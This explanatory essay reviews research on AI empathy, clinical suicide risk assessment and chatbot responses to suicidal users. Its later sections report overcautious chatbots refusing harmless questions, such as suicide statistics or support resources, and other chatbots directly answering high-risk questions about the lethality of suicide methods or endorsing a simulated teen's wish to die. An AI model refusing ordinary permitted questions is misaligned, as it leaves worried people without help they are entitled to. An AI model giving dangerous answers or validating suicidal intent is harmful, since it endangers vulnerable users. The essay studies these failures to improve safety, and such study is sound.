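Other experiments kept the kind of reply the same and changed who people believed had written it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes nine such studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote every reply, but participants who were told that a human had written theirs found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, than other participants did.

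In Study 1a by Rubin et al., 725 people described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds while either an AI or another participant supposedly wrote a reply. People rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic when it was labeled as human. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a difference of 0.47.

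The label mattered most for shared feeling and care, which text can't prove. In Zhao's replication, it did not significantly change how well people thought the author understood their feelings, but it did change how far they thought the author shared those feelings and cared. Replies that stressed shared feeling and care also accounted for most of the effect across the nine original studies.

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a labelling experiment in which people rated advice as less empathic when they thought an AI had written it. Ratings were 0.27 standard deviations lower for advice they thought an AI had written alone, and almost as much lower (0.26) for advice they thought a human and an AI had written together.

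These findings don't contradict the blind ratings, because the two kinds of experiment vary different things. One varies the words and the other varies the supposed author. When people see accurate labels, both effects operate at once:

advantage with labels = advantage of the AI's wording − effect of the labels

In the third experiment by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the wording gave the AI a 0.83-point advantage, and the labels reduced that advantage by 0.45 points, leaving 0.38. The balance can differ in other settings. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people received replies to their own problems and, when the labels were accurate, felt equally heard by humans and AI.

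People also tend to choose human empathy when they have the option. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) ran four studies with 691 people, who picked a human over an AI 57–62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they received as more empathic than the human ones. The AI's lead on a seven-point scale was 0.83 points in one study and 0.18 in the next, which used carefully selected human replies instead of ordinary ones.

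The last of these studies is the most realistic, because people wrote about their own lives. The AI replies scored 0.26 points higher than the human replies, but the two were about different situations. Each person had chosen AI for one situation and a human for the other, and may have kept the harder subjects for humans. The human writers were also strangers, so the study can't show how a chatbot would compare with a close friend.

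### Does empathy need feeling?

The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the bioethicist Jodi Halpern argue that AI can't replace human empathy in health care, according to The Daily Californian's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021). They consider simulating empathy impossible because AI can't experience emotion, and immoral because patients in distress deserve empathy from a human.

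Whether a chatbot has empathy depends on the definition. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that in health care, empathy usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A chatbot might meet that standard without feeling any emotion. Two people could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether to call it empathetic, because one thinks empathy requires feeling and the other thinks it requires only understanding.

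Feeling may matter in practice, though, because it can direct attention. A nurse who feels uneasy when a patient says "I'm fine" too quickly may sit down and ask again. The argument that feeling matters is most persuasive in cases like this, where the patient's words are misleading and somebody has to care enough to doubt them. It would be weaker if a chatbot could reliably notice the same signs without feeling uneasy.

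*Why care resists coding* adds that current AI systems are not answerable within the clinical relationship. If a doctor promises to call on Tuesday and doesn't, the patient can complain, and the doctor may feel ashamed. This objection applies mainly where AI replaces the clinician, and the paper accepts that AI may help a clinician who remains responsible.

The psychologist Anat Perry puts more weight on effort and choice. Perry (2023) states her conclusion in the title, *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, and Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, including Perry, explain the reasoning. People have limited time and emotional energy and don't give them to everyone, so a friend who listens for an hour shows that you matter to them. A chatbot gives up neither when it replies, and it would respond just as warmly to anyone else, so its warmth doesn't show that you are special to it.

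*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) uses this to explain why people devalue AI empathy. We can partly judge from another person's empathy how close the relationship is and whether they will stand by us later. If your neighbour sits up with you after a miscarriage, you can reasonably expect help next month too, but an automated message gives you much less reason to expect later help.

Perry's argument works best for friendship and love, where people often want to know whether they matter to someone in particular. It also helps explain the labelling experiments. The evidence on effort fits it only partly. Wenger and colleagues found that people felt more heard when they thought the author had made an effort, as Perry would expect, but they also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. Participants may have judged effort by the length or polish of the reply, or answered as if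 the AI were a person.

*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, argues that AI's expressions of empathy can help the person who receives them, leaving aside whether AI can really empathise. Human empathy also has serious faults. People tire of empathising, avoid empathising with strangers and favour members of their own ethnic or religious group. ChatGPT showed none of these failings in the researchers' own informal tests, although later work on bias might find some that they missed.

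This argument is most convincing when the goal is relief and no attentive human is available. Someone who can't sleep after a humiliating day at work may just want to calm down, and may not care that the chatbot would have comforted anyone. The loneliness experiments by De Freitas and colleagues showed that people can feel such relief even when they know the companion is artificial, though the relief may not last.

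Inzlicht and colleagues themselves acknowledge dangers, such as the risk that tireless, unconditional empathy could make ordinary friends seem cold or encourage bad behaviour. They think users deserve to know when empathy comes from a machine, even though the labelling experiments suggest that knowing this makes it less effective.

*Do you feel like (A)I feel?* replies to Perry that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on how the recipient sees the person offering it. For example, a parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. This is a fair objection to relying on labelling experiments alone. But the parent does care, so the example could equally suggest that real concern has value beyond the recipient's impression of it, which is close to Perry's view.

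The two sides are partly answering different questions. One asks what a person in distress is owed or wants from a relationship, and the other asks what makes that person feel better. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that developers and users need to recognise that "empathy" covers diverse capabilities. A person who wants help planning a difficult conversation may need only the first part of empathy, while a lonely caller to a helpline may need to know that somebody is there. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues cite research showing that people ring crisis helplines mainly to have someone to talk to.

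### A comforting reply can still be wrong

Neither side's argument establishes whether a chatbot has understood someone correctly. Inzlicht and colleagues list "empathic inaccuracy" as a risk that is always present, and the rating experiments can't measure it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked raters whether a reply reflected the emotions in a short written description, and the raters had no real person's condition to check it against.

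Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has slept three hours a night all week and has never felt so sure of her plan to leave her job and start a company. A reply that echoes her excitement and praises her courage may match her feelings perfectly, and she and most onlookers would probably rate it as very understanding. But she may be manic, and a psychiatrist would want to know whether this had happened before, what medication she takes and how much money she has spent.

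The psychiatrist's questions might annoy her, and she might rate that conversation lower for empathy. Warmth can mislead chatbots as well as people. When asked to judge replies to suicidal people, chatbots tend to overrate warm but unsuitable ones. To test whether a chatbot has understood someone's condition, researchers have to compare its judgement with independent evidence, such as a clinical interview or what happens to the person afterwards.

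## What does it take to assess a person in crisis?

A person in crisis may soon come to serious harm, especially through suicide, self-harm or acute psychosis. Most guidance on assessing them deals with suicide. A clinician assessing a suicidal person tries to find out how the person is now, what is driving the crisis and what would keep them safe. Many services have also tried to use the assessment to predict who will die by suicide, but nobody can do this reliably.

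### What a clinician or crisis worker does

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of US crisis centres that people can call, text or message online. Its *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* requires counsellors to ask everyone whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can choose their own words, but they should ask within about five minutes, or five to seven messages. They ask early because someone who has already acted may need an ambulance before anything else.

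If the person has thought about suicide, the counsellor explores their desire to die, their intent and ability to act, and what protects them. Someone who has wished for years to be dead but does not intend to act needs different help from someone who plans to act tonight. The counsellor then listens to the person's story, agrees a safety plan with them and offers to follow up.

Clinicians do much the same with more time and information. NHS England's guidance *Staying safe from suicide* tells mental health practitioners to read the person's past notes, ask open questions and pay attention to body language. It warns against asking "Can you keep yourself safe?", because a yes or no explains little and the question puts the responsibility on the person in distress. Some people deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear, so practitioners shouldn't take a denial at face value. Asking about suicide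 does not plant the idea, and people are often relieved to be asked.

NHS England gives the example of Jamil, who attempted suicide after his business failed. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business help protect him. A checklist might record only the earlier attempt and the drinking. With the fuller account, a clinician can look for ways to help, for example by asking Jamil whether his brother could help on a bad evening.

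The practitioner and the person then write a safety plan together. A common version has six parts:

1. signs that a crisis may be starting
2. ways of coping that have worked before
3. activities and company that provide distraction
4. friends or relatives to ask for help
5. professionals and crisis lines to contact
6. steps to make the person's surroundings safer

Practitioners normally need an adult's consent to involve relatives, but they can share information without it if there is an immediate risk to life. They also review the plan regularly, because suicidal thoughts can change within minutes.

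### Why experts can't predict suicide

About 17 people die by suicide each day in the UK. Five of them are in contact with mental health services, and according to NHS England, staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. If staff rate nearly all patients as low risk, most deaths will occur in that group even if the ratings are fairly good, so these figures don't prove that the ratings were worthless. To judge the ratings, researchers need to compare the death rate among patients rated low or no risk with the rate among those rated higher.

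Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, pooled 37 studies that combined several risk factors to identify a high-risk group. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The categories were somewhat informative, but about 95% of high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the deaths were among patients outside the high-risk group. Newer studies did no better than older ones, and the true difference between the groups may be smaller because studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

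Clinicians' own judgement is not much better. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of clinicians' predictions about which patients would harm themselves after leaving hospital. Clinicians had rated 70% of the patients who later harmed themselves as not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they rated as high risk did not harm themselves.

Some researchers hoped machine learning would do better, since an algorithm can weigh thousands of details in a patient's records. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed groups of people over time, the algorithms flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and correctly cleared 95% of those who did not. But suicide was so rare that only about 6% of the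 people flagged would die that way.

Some studies reported much more impressive results because of how they chose their participants. A study that compares 500 people who harmed themselves with 500 who didn't makes self-harm look far more common than it is. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

Algorithms might still help a health service decide where to direct scarce care. In one study, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. Spittal and colleagues object that a service using this cut-off would miss about half the deaths and give most of its intensive care to people who didn't need it. Their objection is strong when the care is a hospital admission, which is expensive and can be frightening, but weaker when it is an extra phone call.

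### How rare events defeat a fairly good test

Some well-known warning signs are associated with a much higher risk of suicide but are poor predictors of who will die by it. Teismann and colleagues describe a study of more than 80,000 people in which those who thought about death or self-harm nearly every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide over four years as those who never had such thoughts, but only about 1 in 300 of them died by suicide.

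Bayes' theorem shows how the rarity of an outcome affects a test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The base rate is how common the outcome is. The chance that a flagged person goes on to have the outcome, called the positive predictive value, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

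In the studies that Large and colleagues pooled, a high-risk rating had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. Suppose a test this accurate screens a million people, of whom 100 will die by suicide within a year, roughly the rate in the general population. It would flag 56 of those 100, along with about 210,000 people who will not die by suicide that year.

| | Die by suicide within a year | Do not | Total |
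|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 209,979 | 210,035 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 789,921 | 789,965 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The test flags about 210,000 people who will not die by suicide to find 56 who will. A flagged person's risk is about 1 in 3,750, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the whole population. With the sensitivity and specificity that Spittal and colleagues found for machine learning, a flagged person's risk would be about 1 in 1,100, a clear improvement, but more than 99.9% of the alarms would still be false.

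Clinicians usually work with people at much higher risk, such as patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital. But they need to assess risk over the next few days, not the next year, and fewer people die in a shorter period. Teismann and colleagues used published death rates after discharge to estimate that there would be about 77 false alarms for every correct prediction over a year, 660 over the first week and 4,600 over a single day.

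These figures are illustrative because they assume the same sensitivity and specificity for every period, although both come from studies that mostly lasted years. A test designed to detect immediate danger might do better. "False alarms" over one week also include people who die two months later and people who survive because the alarm brought help. Morgan (2021), in *Predicting short-term suicide risk*, points out that a prevented suicide is a "non-event" for which clinicians get no credit.

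Suicidal intent also changes quickly. Morgan, a psychiatrist, reviewed three small groups of patients who had died by suicide in hospital or within two months of leaving. About half had gone through periods of misleading improvement, some of them within a single day. One woman happily organised a charity walk, then took her own life the following weekend after going home to an unresolved family crisis. Morgan did not study the many patients who improve and stay well, so these cases don't show that improvement is a warning sign. They do show why a patient's reassuring answer may no longer be true two days later.

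Even a skilled interviewer can't identify every suicidal person by asking. According to Teismann and colleagues, about 50–60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't tell anyone, and 11–17% of those who attempt suicide report having had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand.

### Helping without a prediction

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use risk scores, or categories such as "low" and "high", to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. Clinicians can assess suicidal people without predicting what they will do, and Teismann and colleagues describe ways to do this that can be combined.

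In a needs-based assessment, the clinician asks what caused the crisis, what keeps it going and what would help the person feel safer. The clinician may begin by asking the person to tell the story of when they came closest to suicide, which usually takes about ten minutes. If a man's suicidal thoughts return whenever a debt collector rings, he may need debt advice and someone to be with him after those calls, whatever his statistical risk. The main drawback of this approach is that it has no rule for when a clinician must step in.

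A severity-based assessment looks at how serious the person's suicidal thoughts and behaviour are now. The clinician asks how often the thoughts come, how long they last, whether the person can control them and how close the person has come to acting on them. People in more serious danger get more care. Doctors treat chest pain similarly, acting because the possible harm is grave rather than first predicting which patients will die.

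Measuring severity doesn't fully solve the problem of prediction, because most people with severe suicidal thoughts will survive the coming weeks and some with milder thoughts will not. It also doesn't explain what caused the crisis. Teismann and colleagues therefore recommend using a person's needs to decide what kind of help they get and severity to decide how much.

They would allow treatment against a person's will only if the person can't make decisions about their own safety, for instance because they can't understand or weigh the options. Clinicians disagree about how to judge this, since hopelessness and extreme mental pain can distort the reasoning of someone who otherwise seems lucid.

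The evidence for these methods is promising but incomplete. When a mental health service on Australia's Gold Coast replaced risk categories with a combination of the two approaches, the number of people returning after another suicide attempt fell by 35%, according to research that Teismann and colleagues cite, though other changes at the service could have contributed. Morgan wants clinicians to keep asking about suicidal thoughts and to plan for whatever might go wrong before the next appointment, but his version was untested when he proposed it.

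If experts can't predict suicide, it would be unfair to dismiss a chatbot just because it can't either. It would be fairer to compare them on the rest of an assessor's work, which is to understand the crisis, agree what to do and make sure that someone does it.

### Crisis support by text

Counsellors on text-based crisis lines can do much of this work without hearing or seeing the person. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg et al., 2026) reviewed seven studies of such support. When trained counsellors wrote the replies, users' distress fell, and the results were comparable to those of telephone lines. In the largest survey, of 13,130 people who used the US Lifeline's online chat, two thirds of the suicidal users found it helpful and 45% said they were less suicidal by the end.

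Most of these studies compared the same people before and after a conversation and had no comparison group that went without one. Users may have calmed down anyway, and those who left in frustration may have skipped the survey. The studies are therefore good evidence that people often feel better after texting a counsellor, but they do little to show that text lines prevent suicide. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), who work at the US service Crisis Text Line, agree in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* that the evidence is insufficient to show that such services reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people.

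Having a counsellor seems to help beyond the chance to write. Spahn and colleagues also reviewed a study of a moderated Dutch forum where suicidal people wrote to one another. Only 35% of users felt better afterwards, while 53% noticed no change and 12% felt worse. The survey covered only 106 people and used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 young adults in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a text line. The interviewees liked the privacy and the chance to edit a message before sending it. But human counsellors, like chatbots, can sound as if they are following a template. Many interviewees disliked generic replies, and one complained of getting "the same deal every time".

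### What a chatbot lacks

A chatbot can ask the Lifeline's two required questions and help write a safety plan. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* describes a supervised chatbot that completed structured assessments while keeping a therapeutic tone, and the paper also stresses clinicians' central role. But completing a form is only a small part of an assessment, and general-purpose chatbots lack several things clinicians rely on.

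#### Voice, face and surroundings

A typed message doesn't show that someone is crying, slurring their words or sitting in a room they haven't left for a week. Human counsellors who work by text miss these signs too, but still seem to help. Transcripts can also be surprisingly informative. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with 108 clinicians. The clinicians watched videos of interviews with a trained actor who played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia, while the models read only the transcripts. GPT-5.1 matched an expert panel's ratings on 72% of items, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians, most of whom were early in their careers.

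GPT-5.1 worked from transcripts without video, which mattered for signs that an interviewer has to see or hear, such as restlessness or flattened emotion. It marked 63% of these items "not assessable", which was often reasonable given only a transcript, but individual clinicians rarely did so. A human conducted each interview, so the study doesn't show whether a chatbot would have asked the right questions. The actor was also not in a real suicidal crisis.

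Companies could give chatbots access to a microphone or camera, and some chatbots already hold spoken conversations. But the sound of a person's voice may not add much to an assessment. *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* cites an earlier system that analyzed the sound of patients' speech. Given one patient at risk and one who was not, it would have correctly identified the at-risk patient about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Depression itself makes speech slower and flatter, so these signs don't clearly separate suicidal patients from other depressed patients.

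#### Medical history

A chatbot normally has only the information the user has typed, sometimes including details stored from earlier chats. That may not include a suicide attempt last year or a recent change in medication. Counselors on many text lines lack the same information because the lines are anonymous. A company could provide some of it to its chatbot by letting willing users connect their health records.

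Better records could help with planning, because someone too distressed to remember what got them through their last crisis might have written it down in an old safety plan. They would not solve the problem of prediction, since many of the algorithms that Spittal and colleagues reviewed already used such records.

#### Checking what people say

Clinicians can't be sure whether a patient is telling the truth either, but they have ways to check. They can compare what the patient says with past notes, speak to a relative if the patient agrees, or see the patient again a few days later. When a worried friend contacts 988, the counsellor can set up a three-way call with the person at risk.

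A chatbot usually has only the user's account to judge by. If a man writes that he wants to die and then says he was joking, the chatbot can ask more questions, but the answers will come from the same man. Anonymous text counsellors have much the same problem. A chatbot could offer to bring in someone the user trusts, although someone determined to hide their intentions would probably refuse.

#### Following up

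Crisis services can contact a person again after the immediate crisis. In a study of 550 callers that Spahn and colleagues reviewed, about 80% of those who received follow-up calls believed that the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, so although it shows how much people valued the calls, it can't establish how many lives they saved.

Contact by text can also last a long time. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 100 young women and girls who used a German crisis chat, those whom experts rated at very high risk had a median of 33 counselling sessions.

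A company could easily program a chatbot to send a message the next morning, but it is harder to decide what should happen if the person doesn't answer. A counsellor who is worried by the silence can consult a supervisor and decide whether to do more. An unanswered automatic message helps only if the company has staff who will act on it.

#### Authority to send help

Crisis counsellors rarely ask emergency services to go to someone, though they can do so even without the person's consent if they believe a life is in danger. Vibrant's *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) reports that a small percentage of calls to the 988 network lead to contact with emergency services. At Crisis Text Line, fewer than 1% of conversations lead to an ambulance or police response, according to LaForge and colleagues.

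This power can save a life, but it can also discourage people from speaking openly. Some of the young adults in Oregon worried that a text line would send the police or have them taken to hospital. A chatbot that can't call anyone may therefore seem safer to confide in, but it has fewer options if the person is about to act.

If chatbots could call emergency services automatically, false alarms would again be a problem. On a service with 800 million weekly users, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 8 million false alarms a week. It may be better for the chatbot to connect the user directly to a human counsellor, which Zuromski and colleagues call a "warm handoff". Some chatbot services already let users contact a crisis line from the chat window. But nobody has yet shown that a warm handoff improves outcomes, and crisis lines would need enough counsellors to answer.

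#### Accountability

After a 988 centre sends emergency services, 988 Lifeline advises the staff involved to review the decision with a supervisor and consider whether a less forceful response could have kept the person safe and whether anyone needs more training. Clinicians may also have to justify their decisions to a court or a professional regulator. The legal test is typically whether they assessed the patient carefully and acted reasonably on what they could have known, not whether they predicted the outcome.

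Nobody can retrain or discipline a chatbot in this way, but its maker can be held responsible. A company could have clinicians review dangerous conversations, correct the model and report serious failures. The gap is therefore as much in how companies run these services as in the software. Zuromski and colleagues note that the legal duties in handing a user over to a human are still unsettled.

### Do people tell a machine more?

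People may tell a chatbot things they hide from everyone else, which may give it an important advantage. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* cites a meta-analysis in which only 44% of mental health patients who had experienced suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told anyone. In *Non-disclosing youth*, about a quarter of young people said they had held back because they worried their mental health professional would not keep the information confidential.

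Some evidence suggests that machines can make disclosure easier. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* describes a study in which US service members reported more mental health symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in their standard assessment after deployment. However, people may be cautious in an official assessment for fear of hurting their careers, so the difference may have depended on who would see the answers as well as who asked the questions. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* notes other research suggesting that distrust of algorithms in health care could outweigh any such benefit.

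People who confide in a chatbot don't necessarily tell a person. McBain, Cantor and colleagues found in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) that almost a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and most of these users had told nobody about it. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 35 of 42 psychology students who had been in therapy had not told their therapist about their chatbot conversations. They may still have discussed the same problems in therapy, so these figures don't show that they were hiding suicidal thoughts.

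Telling a chatbot could be a useful first step for someone who isn't ready to tell anyone else. A girl who types at two in the morning that she wants to die has put it into words, perhaps for the first time, and the chatbot could help her work out how to tell her mother. But if she tells only the chatbot, the people who could stay with her that night won't know she is in danger.

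## How do chatbots respond when someone is suicidal?

When someone tells a popular chatbot outright that they want to die, it usually expresses concern and suggests a crisis line. Chatbots are less reliable when someone hints at suicidal thoughts over several messages, as many people do. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which researchers or companies write or simulate a suicidal user's messages and compare the chatbot's replies with what clinicians would want.

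### Five messages of rising risk

*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots in July and August 2026: ChatGPT running GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini running Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. The researchers invented 12 users and wrote five messages for each. Eight users became suicidal. Four of them said so more and more plainly, while the other four hinted at death, played down the danger or contradicted themselves. The last four of the 12 users were in severe distress but not suicidal, so the researchers could count false alarms.

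All eight suicidal users began with general distress, gave the first real warning sign in the third message and were in immediate danger by the fifth. Before the test, three mental health experts decided how urgent each reply should be and set a deadline for the chatbot to direct the user to real-world help. A chatbot passed only if it recommended a clear and sufficiently urgent step by that deadline and made no serious error, such as advising the user to wait or to keep the problem secret.

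The researchers presented the same messages in three ways. In the first, the chatbot saw only the latest message. In the second, it saw all the messages so far in a single new prompt, with an instruction to consider all the information. In the third, it had an ordinary continuous conversation that included its own earlier replies. The researchers paired each of three chatbots with each of eight suicidal users, for 24 runs of each kind.

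| What the chatbot saw | Suitable help by third message | By fourth | By fifth | Within the experts' deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 1 of 24 | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| All messages gathered in one prompt | 11 of 24 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Continuous conversation | 1 of 24 | 10 | 13 | 12 |

The continuous conversation is the closest to normal use, and the chatbots gave suitable help in time in only half of those runs. In 11 of the 24, they still hadn't given it when the user was in immediate danger. They did little better than when they saw only the latest message, even though the conversation included the earlier warning signs. They also asked directly about suicidal thoughts or safety less often than with the gathered prompt (56% against 73% of replies to the third and fourth messages).

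These averages combine chatbots that performed very differently. The published totals imply that in continuous conversation, ChatGPT gave timely help to at least six of the eight suicidal users, Gemini to between three and five, and Doubao to at most one. Compared with the gathered prompt, ChatGPT did slightly better in continuous conversation, while Doubao helped seven fewer users, which accounts for most of the overall gap.

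The sample is smaller than 24 runs might suggest, because all three chatbots received the same eight sets of messages. Liu and colleagues therefore treated each invented user as one observation. For seven users, the chatbots did worse in continuous conversation than with the gathered prompt, and for the eighth there was no difference. If the format made no difference, each of those seven results would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of all seven going the same way would be:

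2 × (1/2)^7 ≈ 0.016

The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But the eight stories all came from one research team and escalated at the same pace, so they can't represent the many ways people become suicidal. The comparisons between individual chatbots are even less certain.

It is also unclear why the gathered prompt worked better. It put the warning signs next to one another, removed the chatbot's earlier replies and told the chatbot to consider everything. The instruction alone might explain much of the improvement. Or a chatbot that starts by treating someone as merely stressed may keep doing so. To separate these causes, researchers would need to change one feature at a time, for example by adding the same instruction to a continuous conversation.

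The researchers also fixed the users' messages in advance, so if a chatbot asked whether the person was thinking of suicide, the next message did not answer. A real person might have answered, and the chatbot might then have acted sooner. The researchers also judged only the chatbot's own words, not the crisis notices that an app sometimes displays separately, so real users might have seen somewhat more help.

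With the gathered prompt, the chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 22% of their replies to users who were distressed but not suicidal, compared with 18% in continuous conversation and 12% with the latest message alone. These differences could be due to chance, but they fit the usual trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

### Answers to single questions

Most earlier tests gave a chatbot one message and judged one reply. In the best-known test, published in 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used 30 questions about suicide that 13 clinicians had rated for risk. The questions ranged from requests for statistics to requests for dangerous information. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times. Newer models have since replaced all three.

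In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) report that chatbots did well on questions at the extremes of suicide risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered questions that clinicians rated as very low risk, and none of the three models directly answered those rated as very high risk. In between, the models did not clearly become more cautious as the ratings rose from low to high. ChatGPT and Claude also directly answered some questions about the lethality of different means of suicide.

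Several of the same researchers repeated the test in March 2026 with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, collecting 30,000 replies. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares replies from the companies' public websites with replies from developer access, which other businesses use to build the models into their own products.

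| Clinicians' rating of the question | Direct answers on public websites | Direct answers through developer access |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| Very high risk | 4.6% | 24.8% |

The public versions probably did better because companies add filters and standing instructions to them. A school app or a video game built on the same model may lack these protections. The researchers included no safety instructions when they tested the models through developer access, so products whose makers add their own would probably fall between the two columns.

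One of the 30 questions comes from a person who says they are having suicidal thoughts and wants advice. A direct answer with a crisis number is much better for that question than a refusal. The percentages are therefore most informative for the riskiest questions, where clinicians thought answering could do harm.

Newer models from the same company haven't always been more cautious. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the 30 questions to three versions of GPT-5 through developer access. GPT-5 directly answered 34% of the high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 answered 79% and GPT-5.2 answered 56%. On the very-high-risk questions, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 gave almost no direct answers, while GPT-5.1 gave them 14% of the time, mostly because of a single question.

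### How replies go wrong

#### Missed hints

A person may mention losing their job and then ask for a fact that would help them attempt suicide, without saying that they want to die. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study in which chatbots responded inappropriately to such messages at least 20% of the time. A human friend might also miss one such remark, but would probably worry after hearing several in one evening. In another study they describe, researchers posed as a teenage girl who wanted to "join her AI friends in eternity", and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea.

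Chatbots can also misjudge how serious a known danger is. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a test on cases of suicidal military veterans. Three older models rated the most urgent cases too low and the least urgent too high, while GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran.

Chatbots can do better when separate software checks for danger. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* first tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet on accounts based on 180 people's experiences, and found suicidality harder to detect than partner violence or substance misuse. It then tested a supervised chatbot in which one model talked to the user, a second checked for risk and a third carried out the assessment. This chatbot completed the full assessment most of the time. The models were old and the users were simulated, but the result suggests that designers can reduce some of these failures.

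#### Wrong or missing crisis information

A crisis line is useful only if the chatbot gives the right number for the person's country. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study of 29 general-purpose and mental health chatbots. Most offered some emergency contact, but they often couldn't give accurate details. Elbarbary and colleagues report that none of the 29 met the study's standard for an adequate response to a suicidal crisis.

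Other chatbots gave crisis information in milder situations but missed more obvious danger. In another study that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed, only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based advice on preventing it.

#### Warmth in place of judgement

The evidence that chatbots overrate warm but unsuitable replies comes from another test by McBain and colleagues. They asked older models to rate possible replies in 24 imaginary situations and compared the ratings with suicide experts' ratings. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports the results as scores, where a lower score means closer agreement with the experts.

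| Model | Score | Roughly comparable human group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 | Better than trained mental health professionals |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | Counsellors with a master's degree |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | Untrained school staff |

All three models rated the replies as more suitable than the experts did. Claude's overall judgement was still better than that of typical trained professionals, despite its bias towards warmth. The test measured only how well the models recognise good replies, which is a different skill from writing them.

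#### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots have done worse than general-purpose ones in tests of how chatbots respond to teenagers in crisis. They referred users to help less often and rarely offered crisis information unless asked. Some responded poorly even when the user plainly said they were in danger. Zuromski and colleagues suggest that this is because companies design companions for emotional connection, which may conflict with setting limits. That is plausible, but smaller companies may also have spent less on safety, and the tests can't distinguish between the two explanations.

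#### Needless refusal

A chatbot can also fail by refusing a harmless question. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) gives two examples from McBain and colleagues' 30 questions, either of which someone worried about a relative might reasonably ask. Gemini did not directly answer how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts.

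Stamatis and colleagues also gave the 30 questions to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. Ash directly answered none of the high-risk questions, 18% of the medium-risk ones and only 5% of the very-low-risk ones, which all three GPT-5 versions answered directly 100% of the time. Much of Ash's apparent safety therefore came from rarely answering any question directly, although the paper describes it as better at adjusting its answers to the risk.

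Refusing can also end a conversation at a bad moment. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* compares a sudden refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. Research on therapy links early or imposed endings to worse outcomes, although nobody has shown that a chatbot's refusals have the same effect. A chatbot could instead decline to give dangerous information and keep talking with the person about what has happened to them.

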